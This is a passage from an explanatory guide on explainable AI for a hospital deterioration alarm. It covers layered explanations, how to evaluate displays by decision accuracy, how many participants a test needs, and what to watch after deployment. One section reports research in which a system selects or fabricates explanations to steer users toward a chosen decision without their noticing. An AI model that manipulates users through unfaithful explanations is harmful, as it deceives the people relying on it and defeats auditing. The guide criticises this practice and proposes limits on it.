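| Someone studying a feature attribution | The attribution, with a chatbot that states its limits | A more suitable explanation when needed | Measured for understanding, not for decisions |
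| Planner who has rejected a draft roster | Why-not | What-if | Inferred |
| Novice, grave decision | A prompt to refer the case | Advice with calibrated risk if nobody is available | Judgment |
| Patient the model handles badly | Readings and the reason for giving no advice | How, including known weaknesses | Inferred |

### Fixed displays and layers

The simplest way to implement the choice is a fixed display that shows everyone the same explanation. Staff can learn where to look, and a reviewer knows what the staff saw. But everyone has to read, or learn to ignore, material that only some of them need.

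Layered explanations solve part of this problem by giving a short version first and more on request. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how people move between explanations by giving 24 people six problems about cause and effect in rice farming, education and supply chains. Participants could use an interactive diagram, a text that stated each relationship directly, and a story that put the same facts into a fictional setting.

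All 24 participants used the diagram or its numbers to work out the basic structure, and 20 switched to another source when something specific was unclear. They used the direct text to check details, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease, and the story to understand unfamiliar mechanisms. Fourteen checked their conclusions against another source. Length, repetition or jargon bothered 22 of them. Deng and colleagues describe a repeating four-stage process: finding the structure, noticing a gap, choosing an explanation to fill it, and checking the result.

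The ward's software could follow the same pattern by keeping the readings visible and labeling its buttons with questions, such as "Why this patient?" and "What if a reading changes?" The interviews don't show that such a design improves decisions, because nobody in that part of the research used a fixed display for comparison. Asked about an ideal design, 21 of the 24 participants wanted explanations in layers, on request or adapted to the moment.

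Such answers can overstate demand for explanations. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people tended to accept any explanation they were offered, because it seemed to have no downside. When using a system, though, people may not request explanations. Buçinca and colleagues found that people low in need for cognition seldom asked for available help. Extra detail can therefore go in layers that users open on request, but a warning that every user needs should be on the first screen.

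### Signals that someone needs an explanation

Software could also open an explanation when the user seems to need it. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people about moments when they had wanted an explanation from everyday software. They compiled 17 user behaviors (such as repeated errors), 8 system events, and 14 emotions or physical reactions that could signal this need. For example, a user may need an explanation after mistyping a password several times, but not after doing it once.

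On the ward, a signal might be a nurse opening the same lactate result three times or silencing an alarm the model rated urgent. Such signals could easily produce too many explanations. Suppose a nurse needs an explanation for 10 of every 100 alarms, and the signal appears for 8 of those 10 but also for 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 explanations it triggers would be useful. A small "Why?" prompt would be less disruptive than a window that opens by itself. The catalogue is based on people's memories of ordinary software, so a hospital would have to test any signal with its own staff.

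### Automatic selection

Software can select explanations without waiting for a request or a signal. The simplest method uses written rules, such as "show reasons if the risk is between 20% and 40%" or "give no estimate if the patient is on a ventilator." Staff can read these rules and auditors can check them.

Rules can also adapt the wording to the user. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six AI experts, and observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care with different qualifications and language backgrounds. Their design principles call for explanations that adapt to the user and show why a recommendation makes sense in practice, instead of how the algorithm reached it. A nurse may find such an explanation easier to use, but the clinical reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the model's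 output, so the screen should distinguish those clinical reasons from what determined the output.

A more ambitious method predicts what each explanation will make the user do. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes X-Selector, a system that does this in a stock-trading game. Each day, the AI predicted whether the price would rise, stay about the same or fall. X-Selector could show or hide each of nine explanations, six short texts and three images highlighting parts of the price chart, so it had 2⁹ = 512 combinations to choose from.

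X-Selector uses two models. One predicts the user's order from the situation and the explanations on the screen. The other, trained to make money in the game, produces a suggested order. The system then chooses the combination x that minimizes

|expected user order given c and x − expected suggested order given c|

Here c is the situation, which consists of the day, the AI's price prediction, the user's gains or losses so far, and the order she entered before getting any help. Suppose the suggested order is to buy 500 shares. If the first model predicts that the user would buy 200 shares after seeing all nine explanations, 450 after seeing one image, and 700 after seeing that image with a text, the system shows the image alone. The user sees the price prediction and the chosen explanations but never the suggested order.

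Fukuchi and Yamada tested X-Selector with 39 people in a period when the AI's price predictions were 75% accurate and with 35 people in a period when they were 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three outcomes. They compared the results with those of earlier participants who had seen either all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome.

| AI accuracy | Effect on following the suggested orders | Trading results |
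|---|---|---|
| 75% | Orders matched the suggestions more closely | Generally better than with either simpler display |
| 33% | No closer match | Similar to explaining the likeliest outcome, worse than showing everything |

The success with the accurate AI is encouraging but tentative. Fukuchi and Yamada recruited the comparison groups for an earlier experiment, and they report no significance test for the difference in earnings. The model of the user was also only moderately accurate. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with what people did, even though it had learned from people trading the same stock on the same days. A hospital would have no record of how earlier nurses responded to the same patient, so a model used there would probably make worse predictions.

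### Whether such a system steers the user

A system that chooses explanations for their effect can steer people toward a decision without their knowing it. X-Selector is designed to do this, steering people toward the AI's suggestion whether or not it is right. A vendor could use the same method to raise acceptance of its product's advice, and a lender could use it to make loan officers refuse more applicants.

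Fukuchi and Yamada's defense is libertarian paternalism, the idea that influencing people toward better choices is acceptable if they remain free to choose otherwise. Even showing everything is not neutral, because any display influences people to some degree. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), they reanalyzed an experiment in which a robot emphasized some explanations with its voice and gestures. Of 51 participants, 16 largely followed the system and earned the most. Another 10 traded cautiously and earned the second most, 14 reacted too slowly, and 11 often did the opposite of what the system suggested and earned the least. Fukuchi and Yamada take these differences as evidence that people kept their freedom, and propose adjusting the strength of the influence to each user.

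However, variety does not show that people knew about the influence, and other research suggests that they may not notice it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people respond to feature attributions, then altered the attributions to push decisions in a chosen direction. The four tasks were predicting income, predicting reoffending, detecting biased text and detecting toxic text. Attributions altered to make decisions less fair did so significantly on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and those altered to make decisions more accurate succeeded in three of the four. In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones.

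The altered attributions were essentially invented. The software started from random numbers and adjusted them until they were likely to produce the desired decision. The only constraint was that their total still had to support the AI's recommendation. An explanation can therefore improve decisions even if it gives no true information about the model. That may be tolerable in an experiment, but a nurse who checks a false reason against her patient could reach a dangerous conclusion, and an auditor could not use the explanation.

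The best reply to the objection is to limit what the system may select and why. It should choose only among explanations that accurately describe the model, based on the user's question, the time she has and what she can check, not on how likely they are to make her agree. She should be able to open the explanations it left out and see why it chose the ones it showed. These limits rule out using the present form of X-Selector in a hospital, but they allow a system to follow written rules for when to show reasons for borderline patients or withhold an estimate the model can't support.

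## Testing whether the choice works

Whether a person or a program selects the explanation, someone has to check that users make better decisions with it. The main measure is the accuracy of those decisions, counted separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong. Overall accuracy alone can't show whether the explanation helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them more willing to agree.

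### Two displays compared

Suppose users make 100 yes-or-no decisions with each of two displays, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| All advice followed | 90 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |

With A, users make 82 correct decisions by following 76 right recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. A team that measured only acceptance would choose A, although users make more correct decisions with B.

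The ranking can reverse again when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose the AI advises whether to call the doctor, all its wrong recommendations were to call unnecessarily, and users wrongly rejected only advice to call. A then leads to 14 unnecessary calls and 4 misses, and B to 6 unnecessary calls and 10 misses. The ward gives an unnecessary call a weight of 3 and a miss a weight of 7, so A totals 14 × 3 + 4 × 7 = 70 and B totals 6 × 3 + 10 × 7 = 88. The lower total is better, and A has it whenever a miss is more than 1.33 times as bad as an unnecessary call. If the AI's mistakes were all failures to recommend a call, and users wrongly rejected only advice to wait, B would be better, with a total of 72 against 110 for A.

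The team should decide how to score each outcome before it sees any results. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends describing the task as a decision problem, with a choice of action, an uncertain fact and a score for each outcome.

Accuracy and cost also diverged in a test with professionals. In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues had three fraud analysts review real online purchases, 500 with each display (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). "Revenue lost" is the weighted cost of wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

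| Display | Correct | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score with SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score with LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score with randomly chosen reasons | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

Analysts shown LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but the worst financial result. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so analysts who approved more purchases were right more often but also let more fraud through. The study found no evidence that the explanations helped, and randomly chosen reasons did about as well as real ones. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had reported a gain in accuracy from explanations, but half of its purchases were fraudulent and it did not account for their value.

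### Measuring changes of mind

A user who follows right advice may have reached the same answer alone. To see what the advice changed, researchers record a first answer, show the advice and then record a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

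relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

If a nurse's first answer is wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and she corrects 15 of those answers, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If her first answer is right in 12 cases where the AI is wrong, and she keeps 9 of them, her relative self-reliance is also 0.75. Higher scores are better on both measures.

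These measures leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such cases. But the excluded cases include those where the nurse and the AI make the same mistake, which an explanation might have exposed, so a team should also report the total number of wrong decisions users made.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice can change their behavior, as the experiments on cognitive forcing found. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. If the ward will show the risk immediately, its test should too, and a separate group of nurses without AI can show how well they decide alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a third benchmark to human-alone and AI-alone performance, the best result anyone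 could get by combining the two predictions.

The test should also record time and effort. The median time per case is safer than the average because one nurse being interrupted can distort the average. A rating from 1 to 7 gives a rough measure of effort. A week or two later, the team should give users new cases without the AI, because some effects appear only after the advice has stopped, as in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment.

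### Why ratings and prediction tests mislead

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a display, or to have them predict the AI's output from its explanation, than to measure their decisions. The ability to make such predictions, called simulatability, is the right measure if users need to learn the system, but researchers have often used it as a proxy for how well people will decide.

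In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption with pictures of meals. One explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had AI advice with both kinds of explanation.

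| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy, so it did not reveal the 15-point difference in how well people resisted wrong advice. Trust ratings were also a poor guide. People making decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them, but the similar meals helped them catch more errors. The researchers suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can skip it when making a decision.

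They repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results. Their later experiment in *To Trust or to Think* also supports the warning about ratings. People who trusted or preferred a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found it more mentally demanding were better at finding the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, so people may not be checking the AI when a screen feels easy.

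*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Ratings can't show that a screen works, though they can still reveal that it is confusing or that staff will refuse to use it.

Even watching people closely can give misleading results. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations probably made the participants pay more attention to them. A hospital that interviews nurses during a test should therefore measure their decisions in separate, silent sessions.

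### Running the test

1. Write down the main measure, the error costs, the rules for excluding data and the smallest gain worth having.
2. Recruit people who will use the system.
3. Choose past cases with known outcomes, including enough where the AI was wrong.
4. Randomly assign users to advice alone, advice with a confidence figure, or advice with a confidence figure and an explanation.
5. Apply the time limits and interruptions of the real job.
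6. Analyze the results as planned, then test users again without the AI.

The team writes the plan before seeing the data because afterward it can usually find some measure on which its favorite display does best. Haag found that weaker studies reported larger gains, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

Without a group that sees only the AI's advice, the effect of the advice gets attributed to the explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that explanations add almost 12 points. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, say they would have drawn the same kind of false conclusion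 if their study had not included an advice-only group.

The confidence-only group similarly helps show whether the reasons add anything to the percentage. If nurses do better with "35% risk: lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26" than with a bare alarm, the improvement may come from the 35% alone. A team that can add a fourth group could show it randomly chosen reasons, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did, to test whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence.

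Studies in this area rarely test real users. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or online workers. Testing with these participants can reveal a confusing layout, but not whether a nurse will spot that a seizure explains a high lactate level.

The number of wrong recommendations to include is harder to choose. With only five, one unusual case can move the result by 20 percentage points. Adding more makes the estimate steadier, but users may become unusually suspicious if the AI is wrong far more often than in practice. The AI's error rate in the test can also change which display appears best. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the AI was wrong on half of the science and mathematics problems. People who saw the model's full written reasoning accepted 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. Those who saw arguments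 for and against the answer accepted 68% and 47%. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly.

If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge correctly 73% of the time with the full reasoning and 66% with the two-sided arguments. A team that adds cases where the AI is wrong should therefore report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, then weight the two rates by the AI's real error rate.

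### How many people a test needs

For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For Haag's average gain from explanations, d is 0.09 and n is about 1,940 per group, or 3,880 people in total. A hospital that can recruit 60 nurses, 30 per group, has 80% power only for differences of about 0.72 or more, eight times that average. If its test found no significant difference, that would be very weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

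Letting each nurse use both displays, in random order and on different patients, removes much of the variation between nurses. If their scores with the two displays correlate at 0.7, the test needs about 580 nurses in total. That is still too many for most hospitals, and practice with one display may affect results with the other.

A small team can compare displays using fewer decisions if it measures how often users follow right and wrong advice separately, instead of measuring only overall accuracy. Detecting the difference between A's 82% accuracy and B's 84% would take about 5,500 decisions per display. But A's users followed 70% of wrong advice and B's followed 30%, a difference that about 21 wrong recommendations per display could detect. A's users followed 95% of right advice and B's followed 87.5%, which would take about 220 right recommendations per display to detect. If the AI is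 right 80% of the time, 275 decisions per display would include enough of both.

These counts assume independent decisions. Ten decisions by one nurse provide less information than one decision from each of ten nurses, so the real test should be larger. The test would also show how the displays differ, but not which has the higher overall accuracy. The team would then have to judge, based on how serious each kind of error is, whether catching more bad advice is worth rejecting some good advice.

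The fraud study is a useful model for a team with few experts, because it randomly assigned purchases rather than people to displays. But the analysts worked through the displays in stages, starting with the data alone, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Mixing the displays from case to case would avoid this, if switching doesn't confuse users.

Simulated users can help a team discard poor designs early. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations using software trained to do the task. Of the 17 differences the software predicted, 7 held for real users, 13 held for the better-performing half of them, and none was reversed. Such simulations seem to show what careful people could do with an explanation rather than what busy people will do.

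Language models are not yet a substitute for people in these tests either. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how people's reliance varies with the subject of a question. The closest model was off by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an expected 3.5 for a repeat of the human study. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also predict another model's output without using its explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped.

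### Tracing a bad result

If a display fails, the cause may be the model, the explanation or how the user reads the explanation. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures found in earlier research into types, which the ward can use as a checklist.

| Failure | Example on the ward | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: the model is wrong, or the explanation misdescribes it | The screen blames lactate, but changing lactate barely alters the risk | Correct the model or replace the explanation method |
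| Competing: parts of one explanation conflict | Two closely related readings push the risk in opposite directions | Show their joint effect |
| Unstable: similar cases get different explanations | Two nearly identical patients have different main reasons | Remove randomness from the method, or check the model for sudden jumps |
| Incompatible: different methods disagree | SHAP gives lactate 15.6 points in total, LIME gives 18 per unit | Show one, or label what each measures |
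| Mismatch: the format doesn't suit the question | The nurse asks why this patient was flagged and gets a general rule | Change the type |
| Counterintuitive: the content contradicts what an expert knows | Age 70 appears to lower the risk | Name the reference patient, or investigate the model |
| Biased inference: the user draws a false conclusion | The nurse reads lactate's contribution as the effect of treatment | State the limit, or change the order of information |

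Suppose nurses reject more correct alarms with the explanation than without it. Bove and colleagues recommend first checking that the explanation is faithful to the model, because developers can do this without users and every later check depends on it. Here, the developers would change each input and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. They could then rerun the explanation for the same patient and for similar ones. If the explanation passes, the developers should ask several nurses how they understood it.

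The nurses might say they distrusted the alarm because the screen showed age 70 lowering the risk. If that only reflects the choice of reference patient, the team should clarify the label or choose a different reference rather than change the model. But a surprising explanation can also reveal a real fault, so the team shouldn't hide it just because experts dislike it.

Several failures can occur at once, so fixing the first may not improve decisions. Bove and colleagues leave a formal diagnostic method to later work, so the order of the checks after the first is a matter of judgment.

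### What to watch after deployment

A display that passed its test can stop working as staff get used to it, patients change or the vendor updates the model. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, so the responses in the table are mostly inferred.

| Sign | What to check first | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time falls | Whether staff still catch wrong advice | If they don't, shorten the explanation and add practice cases with errors |
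| Staff accept almost everything | How often the AI is right | Ask for a judgment first on some cases, or show evidence that users can check |
| Staff reject more right advice | Recent false alarms and surprising explanations | Review the threshold or relabel the explanation |
| Staff open the underlying readings less often | Whether the explanation has replaced their own checks | Put the readings beside it |
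| Stated risks no longer match outcomes | Changes in patients, measurements or treatment | Recalibrate, then review the threshold |
| The vendor updates the model | Whether the explanation still describes it faithfully | Correct the explanation and repeat a short user test |

Faster reading is harmless if nurses have simply learned where to look. Practice cases can show whether they have, because the outcomes are known and no patient is at risk.

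The hospital needs an up-to-date estimate of the AI's accuracy before it treats a high acceptance rate as a problem. If staff accept 98 of 100 recommendations and only 80 are right, they must have accepted at least 18 of the 20 wrong ones. If 97 are right, they may have accepted as few as one of the three wrong ones.

Outcomes also vary by chance. Among 200 patients with a stated risk of 35%, between about 57 and 83 would usually deteriorate, so a count of 50 suggests that calibration has drifted, though the alarm may also have caused the drop. If doctors now treat these patients earlier because of the alarm, fewer will deteriorate and the model will look overconfident. Recalibrating it to 25% would then put these patients below the 30% threshold and stop the alarms that were protecting them. Before recalibrating, the hospital should check how many of the patients received urgent treatment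 after an alarm.
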